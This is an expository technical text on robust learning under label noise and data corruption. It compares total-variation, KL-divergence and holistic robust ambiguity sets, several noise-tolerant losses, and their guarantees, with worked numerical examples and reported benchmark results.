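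The worst case replaces an easy photograph and leaves the mislabelled one unchanged. The wrong label raised the average loss from about 0.14 to 0.33, so in this example the empirical risk was already above the clean average. The TV objective guards against the opposite error, a wrong label that matches the model's prediction. The loss on such an example is low, but it would be high under the correct label. A flexible network creates this situation when it fits wrong labels during training.

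For small α, the objective exceeds the empirical risk by α times the difference between L and the smallest training loss. In the example, this excess is 0.1 × 3.9 = 0.39. The excess depends on the extremes of the loss, not its variance, and is proportional to α, whereas the KL objective grows with the square root of its radius.

With the 0–1 loss, L is 1 and the formula reduces to the observed error rate plus α (up to a maximum of 1). If 20% of labels flip at random, a classifier with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 23% of the recorded labels (as calculated in the background section), so the objective with α = 0.2 is 43%. This is a valid but very loose bound on the true error rate, because random flips mostly create disagreements with a good classifier, whereas in the worst case they hide its errors. Adding α to every classifier's error rate does not change their ranking, so training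 on this objective selects the same classifier as ERM.

With a smoother loss, the TV objective can change which model is chosen. If L is a constant, the term αL has no gradient, so the objective affects the choice only by leaving out the easiest fraction α of the examples. In the example, one easy photograph drops out and the other nine count equally, so the mislabelled photograph's share of the gradient weight rises from 10% to 11%.

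### Losses without an upper limit

The formula needs a value for L, but cross-entropy has no upper limit that holds for all models. Bennouna and colleagues treat cross-entropy on neural networks as a bounded loss. This is correct for one network with fixed weights and pixel values in a limited range, because the usual output layer never gives a class a probability of exactly zero. But the bound changes with the weights, and finding it would require searching all possible images for the one the network gets most wrong. The bound may also be large enough to dominate the objective. If some image and label had a loss of 20, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion, the TV objective for the ten photographs would be 2.32, and this hypothetical example would account for 2.0 of it.

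One solution is to limit how confident the model can be. With two classes, replacing each predicted probability p by 0.018 + 0.964p keeps it above 1.8%, so no loss exceeds about 4. The guarantee then applies in full to the cross-entropy of the adjusted model. Another solution is to leave the model unchanged and count every loss above 4 as 4, but the guarantee then covers only the truncated loss, which can be far below the cross-entropy. Truncation also removes the gradient of every example whose loss is above the cap, so the model stops learning from the examples it gets most wrong, which include difficult examples as well as mislabeled ones.

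Bennouna and colleagues instead replace L at each training step with the largest loss in the current minibatch, the small group of examples used to compute that step's gradient. This needs no cap and hardly any computation, but it changes both the training and the guarantee.

The largest loss in the batch depends on θ, so the term αL now contributes to the gradient, and all of its weight goes to one real example. In the ten-photograph example, the mislabelled photograph's weight doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. In a minibatch of 128 with α = 0.1, the hardest example gets a weight of about 0.108, nearly 14 times its usual 1/128. That example may well be mislabelled, which is why *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) lowers the weight of high-loss examples.

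The guarantee becomes weaker because the largest loss in a batch is at most L and usually lower. The computed value, 0.52 in the example, covers only corrupted examples whose correct versions would have a loss of at most 2.0. If the replaced photograph originally had a loss of 4, the clean average would be 0.72 and the computed value would be too low.

In the extreme case, a network memorises its data. Suppose it fits every recorded label with zero loss, including the 10% that are wrong, and its loss on the correct label for each of those mislabelled examples is 4. Its clean average loss is then 0.4. The TV objective with L = 4 is also 0.4, so the bound is exact. If the batch maximum replaces L, the objective is zero, because every loss in the batch is zero. The approximation therefore gives no protection once the network has completely memorised its data, although the extra weight on hard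 examples changes the course of training before that point.

In practice the approximate bound can still hold. Bennouna and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after flipping some labels at random. The training objective was at least as high as the test loss whenever α was about equal to or larger than the share of flipped labels. Random flips are a mild test of the guarantee, since they raise the training loss of any accurate model that has not memorised them. An attacker who chose labels that the model would easily fit could make the training loss far more misleading.

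### Why no lower estimate is safe

Bennouna and Van Parys prove that any estimate guaranteed to hold for every kind of corruption that affects less than α of the data is at least as high as the TV objective, for every θ and every observed distribution. So no other method with this guarantee could give a bound below 43% for the classifier with 5% error.

The proof reverses the first two steps of the coverage argument. Let Q be any distribution in the ball. An adversary who starts from Q can produce exactly the observed data by keeping the part that Q shares with the observed distribution and replacing the rest, which has probability at most α. We therefore cannot rule out Q as the clean distribution from the data. If Q were the clean distribution, any estimate below the average loss under Q would be too low. Since this applies to every Q in the ball, a safe estimate must be at least as high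 as the highest average loss under any of them.

For the ten photographs, the clean sample could consist of nine of the recorded photographs and one with a loss of 4. In that case, any guarantee of an average loss below 0.72 would be wrong. This total-variation result is exact and involves no probabilities, whereas the corresponding theorem for the KL objective concerns the rate at which a probability falls as n grows.

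The theorem also explains why the TV objective, unlike classical robust statistics, does not give less weight to suspicious examples. Tukey and Huber looked for the corrupted fraction of the data and reduced its influence. Bennouna and Van Parys argue that identifying outliers is sound only with some assumption about the clean data, such as a normal distribution or a bounded variance. Without one, a high loss may just as well come from a correct example that the model handles badly.

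Users of real datasets often know more than this. They may know that the images are genuine and only the labels can be wrong, which rules out part of the ball. They may also know how often each type of error occurs. In either case, the lowest safe estimate is below the TV objective, and the theorem no longer prevents a better bound.

### Sets that use knowledge of the noise

Farokhi (2023), in *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance*, assumes that the noise has a known distribution, so that for each true outcome one can state the probability of every possible observation. The ambiguity set contains each distribution Q whose noisy version lies close to the observed data:

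TV(noisy version of Q, P̂) ≤ ε

The TV objective instead compares Q itself with P̂, and its ball has to be large enough to reach from the noisy data to the clean distribution. Farokhi's criticism of such enlarged balls is that they must stay large even when data are unlimited, and that they contain many distributions that the known noise could never have turned into the observed data. In Farokhi's set, the noise model accounts for the corruption and the radius has to cover only sampling error. If there are m possible outcomes, the radius

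ε = √(max{m, 2 ln(2/δ)} / n)

is enough for the set to contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike α, it shrinks to zero as n grows.

The classifier that disagrees with 23% of the recorded labels shows how much this can matter. For one fixed classifier and symmetric noise, the only relevant outcomes are agreement and disagreement with the true label. With known noise of 20%, a true error rate of R produces a noisy error rate of 0.2 + 0.6R. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.027, so the noisy error rate may be as high as 25.7%, which corresponds to a true error rate of 9.5%. With a million examples, this limit on the true error rate falls to about 5.5%. The TV objective with α = 0.2 remains at 43% however many examples there are, and it does not allow for sampling error.

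This precision depends on knowing the noise distribution. Farokhi's main application is privacy, where an organisation deliberately randomises data before releasing them and publishes the method. Sensor manufacturers also often publish the distribution of measurement errors. Annotators' errors have no such published distribution. Farokhi suggests estimating an unknown noise distribution from repeated measurements, which for labels would mean having several people label the same images. If the estimated flip rate is wrong, the set may exclude the true distribution. In the example, if the true flip rate were 10%, the classifier's error rate would be about 16%, well above the supposed limit of 9.5%.

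The method also requires a finite and fairly small number of outcomes. The example meets this requirement by considering one fixed classifier. For photographs, the guarantee cannot cover the classifier that training selects, because m would then have to count every combination of image and label, as in the KL guarantee. For discrete data with few categories, total variation has two practical advantages. Finding the worst case is a linear programme, which existing solvers handle efficiently, whereas KL divergence leads to a nonlinear one. Also, unlike the Wasserstein distance, total variation does not require a distance between categories such as "cat" and "dog".

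As n grows, the robust solution approaches the optimal solution for the clean distribution. Farokhi proves this when the loss is bounded and the smallest probability of observing an outcome correctly is more than m times the largest probability of any particular error, where m is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes and symmetric noise, the noise rate must be below one third. With 100 images and two labels, there are 200 possible outcomes, and the limit falls to about 0.5%. Farokhi suspects that this condition is stricter than necessary and that reversible noise may be enough, meaning noise for which no two clean distributions have the same noisy version.

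An experiment on nearly 2.26 million loans from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club supports this. Farokhi grouped credit ratings, loan sizes and interest rates into a few levels each, added privacy noise at four strengths, and fitted linear models to predict the interest rate. With the heaviest noise, the robust model did better than ordinary regression on the noisy records only once it had enough data. With the next heaviest, it did better at every sample size. With the two lightest, ordinary regression was already almost as good as regression on the clean data, so there was little to gain. The robust model approached the clean result in every case, even when the noise was too heavy for the theorem to apply.

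Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, apply the same idea to continuous data. They assume additive noise with a known distribution and use a Wasserstein ball instead of a TV ball. They maximise a utility, so the worst case is the lowest expected utility in the set. They compare their set with a ball of the same radius built as if the noisy data were clean, and prove that theirs guarantees at least as much utility if the noise leaves the mean unchanged. Intuitively, a concave utility loses more from a fall than it gains from an equal rise, so such noise cannot raise its expectation. Each clean distribution in their set therefore gives at least as much expected utility as its noisy version, which lies in the other ball.

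The "blessing" in the title is the benefit of modelling the noise, not of having it, because the theorem compares two methods that start from the same noisy data. The benefit can disappear if the noise is biased. Hsieh and Gan show that a bias of at most b can reduce the guaranteed utility by up to b times the rate at which the ordinary guarantee falls as its radius grows. Their numerical example divides transmission power among three types of user in a communication network, with 70 to 90 observations per base station and small uniform noise.

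Flipped labels do not satisfy the condition on the mean. Suppose a dataset codes dogs as 1 and cats as 0, and 20% of the labels in each class are flipped. The recorded label then averages 0.8 for dogs and 0.2 for cats, so the noise has a bias of −0.2 for dogs and +0.2 for cats. Any noise on a two-class label has such a bias, because all errors within a class move the label in the same direction.

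## Worst cases in which only the label changes

Label noise leaves the images unchanged, but the total-variation ball also allows for replaced images. An ambiguity set in which only labels change is smaller and gives a tighter bound on the clean loss. It also removes the need for L, the largest possible loss, because the model's output determines the loss for each possible label on each training image.

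### A limited number of wrong labels

Suppose that at most αn of the n recorded labels are wrong. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i with its recorded label, and mᵢ the highest loss that any label would give on the same image. Changing one label raises the average loss by at most (mᵢ − ℓᵢ)/n, whatever happens to the other labels. The worst case therefore changes the labels with the largest gaps:

worst case = R̂ + (1/n) × (sum of the αn largest gaps mᵢ − ℓᵢ)

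The formula assumes that αn is a whole number. Splitting an image's weight among several labels can't raise the maximum, because the average loss is linear in the weights. The set includes the correct labelling, so for every θ the objective is at least the average loss under the correct labels. Like the TV objective, it doesn't account for sampling error. *Robust Binary and Multinomial Logit Models for Classification with Data Uncertainties* (2024) uses this set, with a limit on the number of mislabelled observations, to fit logit models of people's choices.

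If the ten training losses are cross-entropies with two classes, a loss of 0.1 means that the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.905, and the opposite label would have a loss of 2.35. Relabelling one photograph with a loss of 0.1 raises the average from 0.33 to 0.56, which is less than the TV objective of 0.72 at the same α of 0.1. With the 0–1 loss, allowing only labels to change does not lower the bound, because flipping the label of a correctly classified photograph already raises its loss to the maximum of 1. The classifier that disagrees with 23% of recorded labels therefore still has a bound of 43% at α = 0.2.

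Three photographs and three classes show which labels the worst case changes.

| Photograph | Recorded label | P(cat) | P(dog) | P(fish) | Loss | Worst-label loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 3.91 | 3.81 |
| B | dog | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| C | cat | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 3.00 | 1.39 |

The average loss is 0.74. If one label may be wrong, the worst case is photograph A relabelled as a fish, and the objective is 0.74 + 3.81/3 = 2.01. Photograph C has the smallest gap and keeps its ordinary weight, although it looks the most likely to be mislabelled. The KL objective and the batch-maximum version of the TV objective would both give it more weight.

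With cross-entropy, the gap is the logarithm of the recorded label's probability divided by that of the least likely class, so the objective penalises confident predictions. With two classes, the gap is 2.2 when the recorded label has a probability of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. If every recorded label has the same probability p, above one half, the objective is

−(1 − α) ln p − α ln(1 − p)

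which is lowest at p = 1 − α. A network that has memorised its training set with probabilities close to 1 therefore has a very high objective, whereas the batch-maximum version of the TV objective would be close to zero. This doesn't stop the network from learning wrong labels. At p = 0.9 it still predicts every recorded label, including the wrong ones, but with less confidence.

### Averaging over labels

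Label smoothing also discourages confidence, but it averages over the labels instead of taking the worst:

smoothed loss = (1 − α) × (loss on the recorded label) + α × (average loss over all k labels)

The smoothed loss is the expected loss after replacing each label, with probability α, by a random draw from all k classes. Label smoothing thus changes the objective as symmetric noise would on average, without the randomness. For the three photographs with α = 1/3, the smoothed loss is 1.07. It is not an upper bound on the clean loss, because the actual errors may be worse than average.

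Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, define a worst-case counterpart in which each example moves a share α of its weight from the recorded label to whichever other label has the highest loss. Here that raises the empirical risk by α times the average gap, to 1.52. This is lower than 2.01 because each example has its own budget, so the adversary can't concentrate the whole allowance on the most confident predictions. The formula moves weight even when the recorded label already has the highest loss, and it then understates the worst case.

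With two classes, this loss is the same as label smoothing with twice the α. With more classes, it puts the extra weight on the class with the lowest predicted probability. For a photograph of a cat, that class may be "fish", even though annotators rarely mistake a cat for a fish. Label relaxation instead uses the label distribution that gives the lowest loss, so the loss is zero once the predicted probability of the recorded label is at least 1 − α.

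Hanselle and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing and tested it on corrupted images. When they chose the smoothing strength using clean images, the error rate was 25.8%, against 25.1% for ERM. The calibration error, which measures how far the model's confidence differs from its accuracy, fell from 0.159 to 0.140. They added no label noise, so the experiment does not show whether smoothing protects against wrong labels.

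### An adversary that weights the classes

Label-distributionally-robust (LDR) losses also use a worst case for each example, but the adversary chooses weights for the competing classes. Zhu, Ying and Yang (2021), in *Label Distributionally Robust Losses for Multi-class Classification*, start from the scores s_j that a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. If y is the recorded label, the LDR-KL loss is

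max over w of { Σ_j w_j (s_j − s_y + c_j) − λ KL(w‖uniform) } = λ ln[ (1/k) Σ_j exp((s_j − s_y + c_j)/λ) ]

The weights w_j sum to one. The margin c_j is zero for the recorded label and usually a fixed positive number for the others, so that the recorded label's score has to exceed theirs by some amount. The right-hand side has the same form as the dual of the KL objective, with classes in place of training examples and a fixed λ in place of a radius.

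This adversary gives more weight to classes with higher scores. For photograph C it puts most weight on "dog", the highest-scoring class other than the recorded label, whereas the worst relabelling is "fish". LDR-KL therefore pushes the recorded label's score above the others, while the relabelling objective limits the gap. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes up the recorded label's score when there is no margin.

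| λ | What the loss becomes | Weight on "dog" for C | Push on A's recorded label | Push on C's recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Crammer–Singer loss, used in support vector machines | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Cross-entropy minus the constant ln k | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 10 | Between cross-entropy and the limit below | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Infinite | Average score minus the recorded label's score | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

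Cross-entropy pushes eight times as hard on the suspicious photograph C as on A. In the limit of large λ, the push is the same for every example, so a wrong label gets no extra influence from contradicting the model. Without a margin, however, a network can cancel the effect of any finite λ by multiplying all its scores by λ. Zhu and colleagues normalise the scores in their experiments so that λ has its intended effect.

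They prove robustness to label noise only in the infinite limit. In that limit, the loss is symmetric, meaning that its values on all k labels add up to a constant. If the noise is also symmetric and its rate is below 1 − 1/k, the model with the lowest expected loss on noisy labels also has the lowest expected loss on clean labels. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong.

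For finite λ, Zhu and colleagues prove consistency when all classes have the same margin. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimising the loss gives the lowest possible top-m error (the label is not among the m highest scores) for every m, including the ordinary error rate at m = 1. They show that no non-negative symmetric loss can achieve this for both m = 1 and m = 2 when there are three or more classes. LDR-KL avoids this obstacle in the limit of infinite λ because it can be negative, but the scores then need a bound, or the network could lower its loss indefinitely by enlarging them.

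Consistency already protects against some label noise. Symmetric noise below the 1 − 1/k limit shrinks the differences between an image's class probabilities but keeps their order. An unrestricted model trained with cross-entropy or LDR-KL on unlimited noisy data therefore still predicts the right class. A symmetric loss extends this protection to restricted families of models, which may be unable to represent the noisy probabilities.

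Because the infinite limit can make training slow, Zhu and colleagues also propose an adaptive version that chooses λ separately for each example. λ falls as the class weights become more concentrated. In a small synthetic test, λ ended at 8.4 for a mislabelled point and 0.001 for a difficult but correctly labelled one. The rule depends only on how concentrated the weights are, so an example can also get a small λ when the model confidently predicts a class other than the recorded label.

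The adaptive version ranked first and plain LDR-KL second among 15 losses in the paper's benchmark. On part of WebVision, a collection of web images with naturally noisy labels, their accuracies were 70.8% and 70.6%, compared with a published 70.4% for a loss based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### Total variation as the loss itself

KL divergence and total variation can also measure the distance between a label and a prediction, with no ambiguity set or worst case. Write the recorded label as a distribution that gives class y a probability of 1. Its KL divergence from the model's prediction p is −ln p(y), which is the cross-entropy loss. The total variation between the same two distributions is

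½ [ (1 − p(y)) + Σ_{j≠y} p(j) ] = 1 − p(y)

Mean absolute error (MAE) sums the absolute differences without the factor of one half, so it is twice the total variation. Minimising its average over the training set is still ERM, with a different loss.

The total-variation loss is symmetric. Over the k possible labels it adds up to k minus the sum of the probabilities, which is k − 1 for every prediction. To see why this matters, take any loss and let T be the expected sum of its values over all k labels. Symmetric noise makes every wrong label equally likely, so

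noisy risk = (1 − kη/(k − 1)) × clean risk + (η/(k − 1)) × T

If T is constant and η is below 1 − 1/k, all models keep their true order under the noise. With two classes and the total-variation loss, the formula becomes η + (1 − 2η)R, the same as for the 0–1 loss. The two classifiers compared in the background section, which give every correct label probabilities of 0.98 and 0.8, have total-variation losses of 0.02 and 0.20 on clean labels and 0.21 and 0.32 after 20% of the labels flip. The more confident classifier therefore stays ahead, whereas the same flips reversed the order under cross-entropy.

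The argument concerns expected losses, so it doesn't rule out memorisation of a finite sample. A network that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, has a training MAE of zero. In practice, MAE resists memorisation because its gradient is very small for labels to which the model assigns low probability. The total-variation loss has a gradient of magnitude p(y)(1 − p(y)) with respect to the recorded label's score, compared with 1 − p(y) for cross-entropy. At p(y) = 0.01, these are about 0.01 and 0.99.

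The same weak gradient makes it hard for the model to learn correct labels that it doesn't yet predict. *rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) compared losses on small networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, MAE reached 97.7% accuracy with clean labels and 95.9% with half the labels wrong. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, MAE reached only 10%, no better than guessing, while cross-entropy reached 68%.

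### Divergences between cross-entropy and total variation

Jana and Ghosh look for losses that learn more easily than MAE but tolerate more noise than cross-entropy. Their method, rSDNet, measures the distance between label and prediction with the S-divergences, a family with two tuning parameters. If one of them is zero and the other is β, the loss is

Σ_j p(j)^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) p(y)^β + 1/β

As β approaches zero, this becomes cross-entropy, and at β = 1 it is the squared distance between the label and the predicted probabilities.

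These losses aren't symmetric, but for the parameters that Jana and Ghosh allow, T stays within a finite range. If D is the width of that range, the noisy-risk formula implies that the model with the lowest noisy risk has a clean risk of at most

ηD/(k − 1 − kη)

above the best possible. For cross-entropy, T has no upper limit, so the argument gives no bound. Even a finite bound can be weak. For the squared distance with ten classes, D is 9, so at 40% noise the bound is 0.72. A model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a loss of only 0.90.

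The experiments are stronger evidence for rSDNet than the bound is. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with 40% of the labels wrong, rSDNet's best setting reached 86.3% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for cross-entropy and 74.9% for MAE. Generalised cross-entropy, an older loss that also lies between those two, reached 86.0%, so rSDNet's advantage over existing robust losses was small. The advantage was larger on CIFAR-10, where one rSDNet setting reached 52.7% at the same noise rate, compared with 49.0% for the best alternative.

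Jana and Ghosh report that rSDNet performs consistently without collapsing, but this depends on the setting. One setting within their recommended range reached 53.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise but only 36.9% with 10% noise. Less noise should make the task easier, so the lower figure suggests that training failed.

### Comparing predictions and labels across the whole dataset

MAE measures the total variation between one label and one prediction. Wei and Liu (2020), in *When Optimizing f-divergence is Robust with Label Noise*, instead measure how strongly predictions and labels depend on each other across the dataset. Training maximises the divergence between the joint distribution of predictions and labels and the distribution that would result if the two were independent.

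Suppose half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and a classifier is right on 95% of each. The probability that a photograph shows a dog and is classified as one is 0.475, compared with 0.25 if prediction and label were independent. All four combinations of prediction and label differ from independence by 0.225, up to sign, so the total variation is 0.45. If 10% of dog labels and 30% of cat labels are then flipped, the recorded label is "dog" with probability 0.9 for dogs and 0.3 for cats. The difference between these probabilities is 0.6, compared with 1 for clean labels. The flips therefore multiply every classifier's total variation by 0.6, which lowers this one's to 0.27.

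The noise therefore leaves the order of classifiers unchanged even when the two flip rates differ, and one can train without knowing either rate. Wei and Liu prove this for any family of classifiers when the flip rates sum to less than one. MAE is robust to unequal flip rates only under further conditions, such as that some model has zero loss on clean labels. For other divergences, including KL, the noise adds a bias term that can change the order. Wei and Liu prove that most of these divergences are also robust under narrower conditions, with two balanced classes, equal flip rates and a restricted set of classifiers.

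Preserving the order helps only if the measure ranks classifiers well on clean data. If a classifier calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, its predictions depend on the labels as much as a perfect classifier's do. Wei and Liu's training procedure distinguishes the two by rewarding a match between a photograph's prediction and its own label and penalising a match with another photograph's label. They prove that maximising total variation gives the most accurate classifier when there are two equally common classes, but the result doesn't hold in general.

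On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, models trained with the total-variation measure were 0.8 percentage points less accurate than those trained with cross-entropy. When about 55% of the labels were wrong and the errors were spread over all classes, they reached 85.6% accuracy, against 71.4% for cross-entropy. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing images with real annotation errors, they reached 73.1%, against 68.9% for cross-entropy.

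Errors confined to pairs of classes were harder to handle. When about 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong and each class could be confused with only one other, total variation reached 64.0% accuracy and cross-entropy 61.8%. Peer loss, another method that needs no noise rates, reached 69.7%, while the KL version of Wei and Liu's measure fell to 46.6%. Wei and Liu suggest that this noise unbalances the classes and that training settles early on a poor solution.

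## Why protection against one error does not cover another

If an ambiguity set contains the true distribution P, the worst-case objective bounds the true risk for every model. Sampling error, wrong labels and small changes to the inputs each move the training data away from P in a different way, so a ball that allows for one error can exclude P, whatever its radius, when the data contain another. The objective may still bound the loss when P lies outside the ball, so each case requires checking both whether the ball contains P and whether the objective bounds the loss. Bennouna and Van Parys's holistic robust (HR) set covers all three errors by undoing them one at a time.

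### Clean samples of continuous data

When P is continuous, KL(P̂‖P) is infinite and the total variation distance between P̂ and P is 1. So no KL ball of finite radius around P̂ contains P, and no TV ball around P̂ with radius α below 1 contains it.

The KL objective can nevertheless bound the true risk R of a model fixed in advance, because only the model's losses matter and not the images behind them. By the dual for KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ r, the objective is below R only if some number ν ≥ L satisfies

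Πᵢ (ν − ℓᵢ)/(ν − R) > e^(rn)

For any fixed ν, each factor has expected value 1, because the expected value of ℓᵢ is R. The factors are independent, so their product also has expected value 1. Since the product is non-negative, it exceeds e^(rn) with probability at most e^(−rn). The minimising ν depends on the sample, but allowing for this only multiplies this bound by a factor that grows polynomially with n. The argument holds even if the ball does not contain P, provided the model is chosen before seeing the data.

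The TV objective can offer the same protection as the KL objective, but its bound is looser. By Pinsker's inequality, every Q with KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ r lies within total variation √(r/2) of P̂, so the TV objective with α = √(r/2) is at least as high as the KL objective. For 100 photographs and r = 0.03, e^(−rn) is 5% and α is 0.122. If a classifier gets 5% of the photographs wrong, the TV objective bounds its error rate at 17.2% and the KL objective at 12.2%.

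### Wrong labels and the direction of the divergence

Now suppose that data are unlimited, so there is no sampling error, but some labels are wrong. Each image x has one correct label, and the recorded label is wrong with probability η whatever the image. The clean distribution gives the correctly labelled pair a probability of P(x), and the noisy distribution gives it (1 − η)P(x). The remaining probability η goes to wrongly labelled pairs, which never occur in the clean distribution. Therefore

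KL(noisy‖clean) = ∞

KL(clean‖noisy) = ln(1/(1 − η))

and the total variation is η. The finite divergence is about 0.105 at 10% noise, 0.223 at 20% and 0.511 at 40%. Once r reaches this value, the ball KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r contains the clean distribution. The ball KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ r, which suits sampling error better, never does.

The finite value is a special case of an inequality that *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) uses to fit simulators to contaminated data. If a share 1 − ε of the observed data comes from Q and the rest from any other source, then KL(Q‖observed) is at most ln(1/(1 − ε)). The bound therefore holds even if the contamination affects the images as well as the labels.

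With a finite sample, correcting even one label makes the KL divergence infinite in both directions. But if a share η of the examples is mislabelled, the ball KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ ln(1/(1 − η)) contains the distribution that drops them and weights the rest equally. When the noise does not depend on the image, the remaining examples are a random sample from P. The objective is therefore at least the average loss on this slightly smaller clean sample.

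Dropping the mislabelled photograph from the ten training losses gives an average of 0.14. The worst case at r = 0.105 instead raises that photograph's weight from 0.10 to about 0.26, so training concentrates on the wrong label even though the bound holds.

The objective based on KL(P̂‖Q) can also bound the clean loss, although its ball excludes the clean distribution. In the earlier example, the network that memorised its training labels, 10% of them wrong, has an average clean loss of 0.1L. Its KL objective is (1 − e^(−r))L, which bounds the clean loss if r is at least 0.105. A radius chosen for sampling error can be much smaller. With 10,000 examples, r = 0.0005 brings e^(−rn) below 1%, but the objective is then only 1/200 of the clean loss. More data reduce the radius needed for sampling error but not the one needed for wrong labels.

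### Equal noise rates, unequal harm

If the probability η(x) of a wrong label varies between images, KL(clean‖noisy) is the average of ln(1/(1 − η(x))), which is at least ln(1/(1 − η)), where η is the overall noise rate. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives each subgroup of the data its own noise rate and calls noise "subgroup-concentrated" when it affects only some subgroups. Suppose one subgroup makes up 20% of the data, half of its labels are wrong, and all other labels are correct. The overall noise rate is 10%, but the divergence is 0.139, compared with 0.105 if the noise were spread evenly. If every label in a subgroup is wrong, the divergence is infinite because that subgroup's correct examples never appear in the noisy data, so reweighting cannot recover them.

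Total variation depends only on the overall noise rate, so the TV objective makes the same allowance for harmless and harmful noise. The table compares two kinds of noise, each with an overall rate of 30%. The comparison assumes equal numbers of cats and dogs, unlimited data and a flexible model that learns to predict the more likely label for each image.

| Noise | What the model learns | Disagreement with recorded labels | TV bound, α = 0.3 | True error |
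|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of labels flip in each class | The correct label | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| 60% of dog labels flip, no cat labels | "Cat" for every photograph | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The bound is exact for the useless classifier and 60 percentage points too high for the perfect one. Both bounds are valid, but comparing them would lead us to choose the wrong classifier.

### Small changes to every input

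Evasion can change every image by a small amount. If each photograph in a finite sample becomes slightly brighter, the original and altered samples have no image in common. The total variation distance between them is then 1, and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions.

Total variation is less sensitive to small shifts when the distributions have smooth densities, but only in few dimensions. If a pixel's values follow a normal distribution, shifting them by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a total variation distance of 0.04 between the original and shifted distributions. For an image of 3,072 independent pixels of this kind, the same shift in every pixel gives a distance of 0.994.

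Unlike the previous errors, this one can make both objectives underestimate the true loss at every useful radius. If a model has zero loss on every training image and the maximum loss L on every altered one, the TV objective is αL and the KL objective is (1 − e^(−r))L, while the true loss is L. Bennouna and Van Parys suggest that this weakness helps explain why the Wasserstein distance is more popular in practice than KL divergence.

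The usual defence against evasion is adversarial training, which replaces each training loss with the highest loss over a set N of allowed changes to the image. It does not protect against sampling error, and it may make overfitting worse. Its overfitting gap is the expected difference between test and training loss when both include the worst allowed changes. Bennouna and colleagues prove that this gap equals ERM's gap on adversarially altered data plus a non-negative term. The term arises because the worst changes depend on the model, so a model fitted against one set of changes is tested against different ones on new data.

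The proof assumes that the model and the worst changes form a saddle point, which holds for convex losses but not for neural networks in general. The theorem also compares adversarial training with ERM on altered data, so it does not prove that adversarial training overfits more than ERM on the original images.

The next table gives the distances for each error. The "target" is the distribution that the ball should contain.

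| Difference between training data and target | KL(training‖target) | KL(target‖training) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, m possible examples | At most r with probability at least 1 − (n + 1)^m e^(−rn) | Infinite if the sample lacks any possible example | Tends to zero as n grows |
| Sampling, continuous data | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |
| Wrong labels at rate η for every image, unlimited data | Infinite | ln(1/(1 − η)) | η |
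| Wrong labels at rates η(x) averaging η, unlimited data | Infinite | Average of ln(1/(1 − η(x))) | η |
| Wrong labels on a share η of a finite sample, compared with its corrected version | Infinite | Infinite | η |
| Small changes to every image in a finite sample | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |

### Undoing the errors one at a time

Suppose that someone draws n examples from P, and that mistakes or an attacker then replace up to αn of them and slightly change the rest. The HR set works backwards from P̂:

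1. **Corruption.** Take any distribution Q′ that results from moving at most a share α of P̂'s probability anywhere and the rest by changes within N. The original sample is one such distribution.
2. **Sampling.** Take any distribution Q with KL(Q′‖Q) ≤ r.

The HR set contains every Q that these two steps can produce, and the HR objective is the highest average loss of any distribution in the set. In the experiments, N contains all changes to the pixels up to a given size and no changes to the label. The distance in the first step is a variant of the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. It is the smallest probability, over all ways of pairing examples from P̂ with examples from Q′, that the two examples in a pair differ by a change that is not in N.

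If N allows no changes, this distance is total variation. The HR objective then becomes the TV objective at r = 0 and the KL objective at α = 0. If r and α are both zero and N allows changes, it becomes adversarial training.

Evasion happens at test time, so strictly speaking the changes in N should come after the sampling step. Bennouna and colleagues prove that moving them there does not change the worst-case average loss.

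One can compute the objective by finding the worst corruption first and then applying the KL objective to the result. For the ten training losses with no changes in N, α = 0.1, r = 0.013 and a largest possible loss of 4, the first step replaces the loss on an easy photograph with 4, which raises the average from 0.33 to 0.72. The second step raises it to 0.94. The KL objective on the original losses is 0.43, an increase of only 0.10. Its effect is larger after the corruption step because the loss of 4 raises the standard deviation from 0.57 to 1.23.

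### Corruption before or after sampling

The HR set is designed for an adaptive adversary, who sees the sample before corrupting it. An oblivious adversary corrupts the source before the sample is drawn. To work back from the sample to the original source, we must then allow for sampling first and corruption second, which reverses the order used in the HR set. For the ten losses, the reversed order gives 0.82 instead of 0.94.

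An example with the 0–1 loss shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on its training data, with α = 0.1 and r = 0.01. The HR objective is then 14.8% and the reversed version is 11.0%. Suppose also that the true error rate is 14.8% and there are 300 examples. An adaptive adversary can hide every error if the sample contains no more than 10% errors, which has a probability of at most 5%. An oblivious adversary can lower the error rate at the source to 4.8%, but the sample must then contain no errors, which has a probability of about 4 in 10 million.

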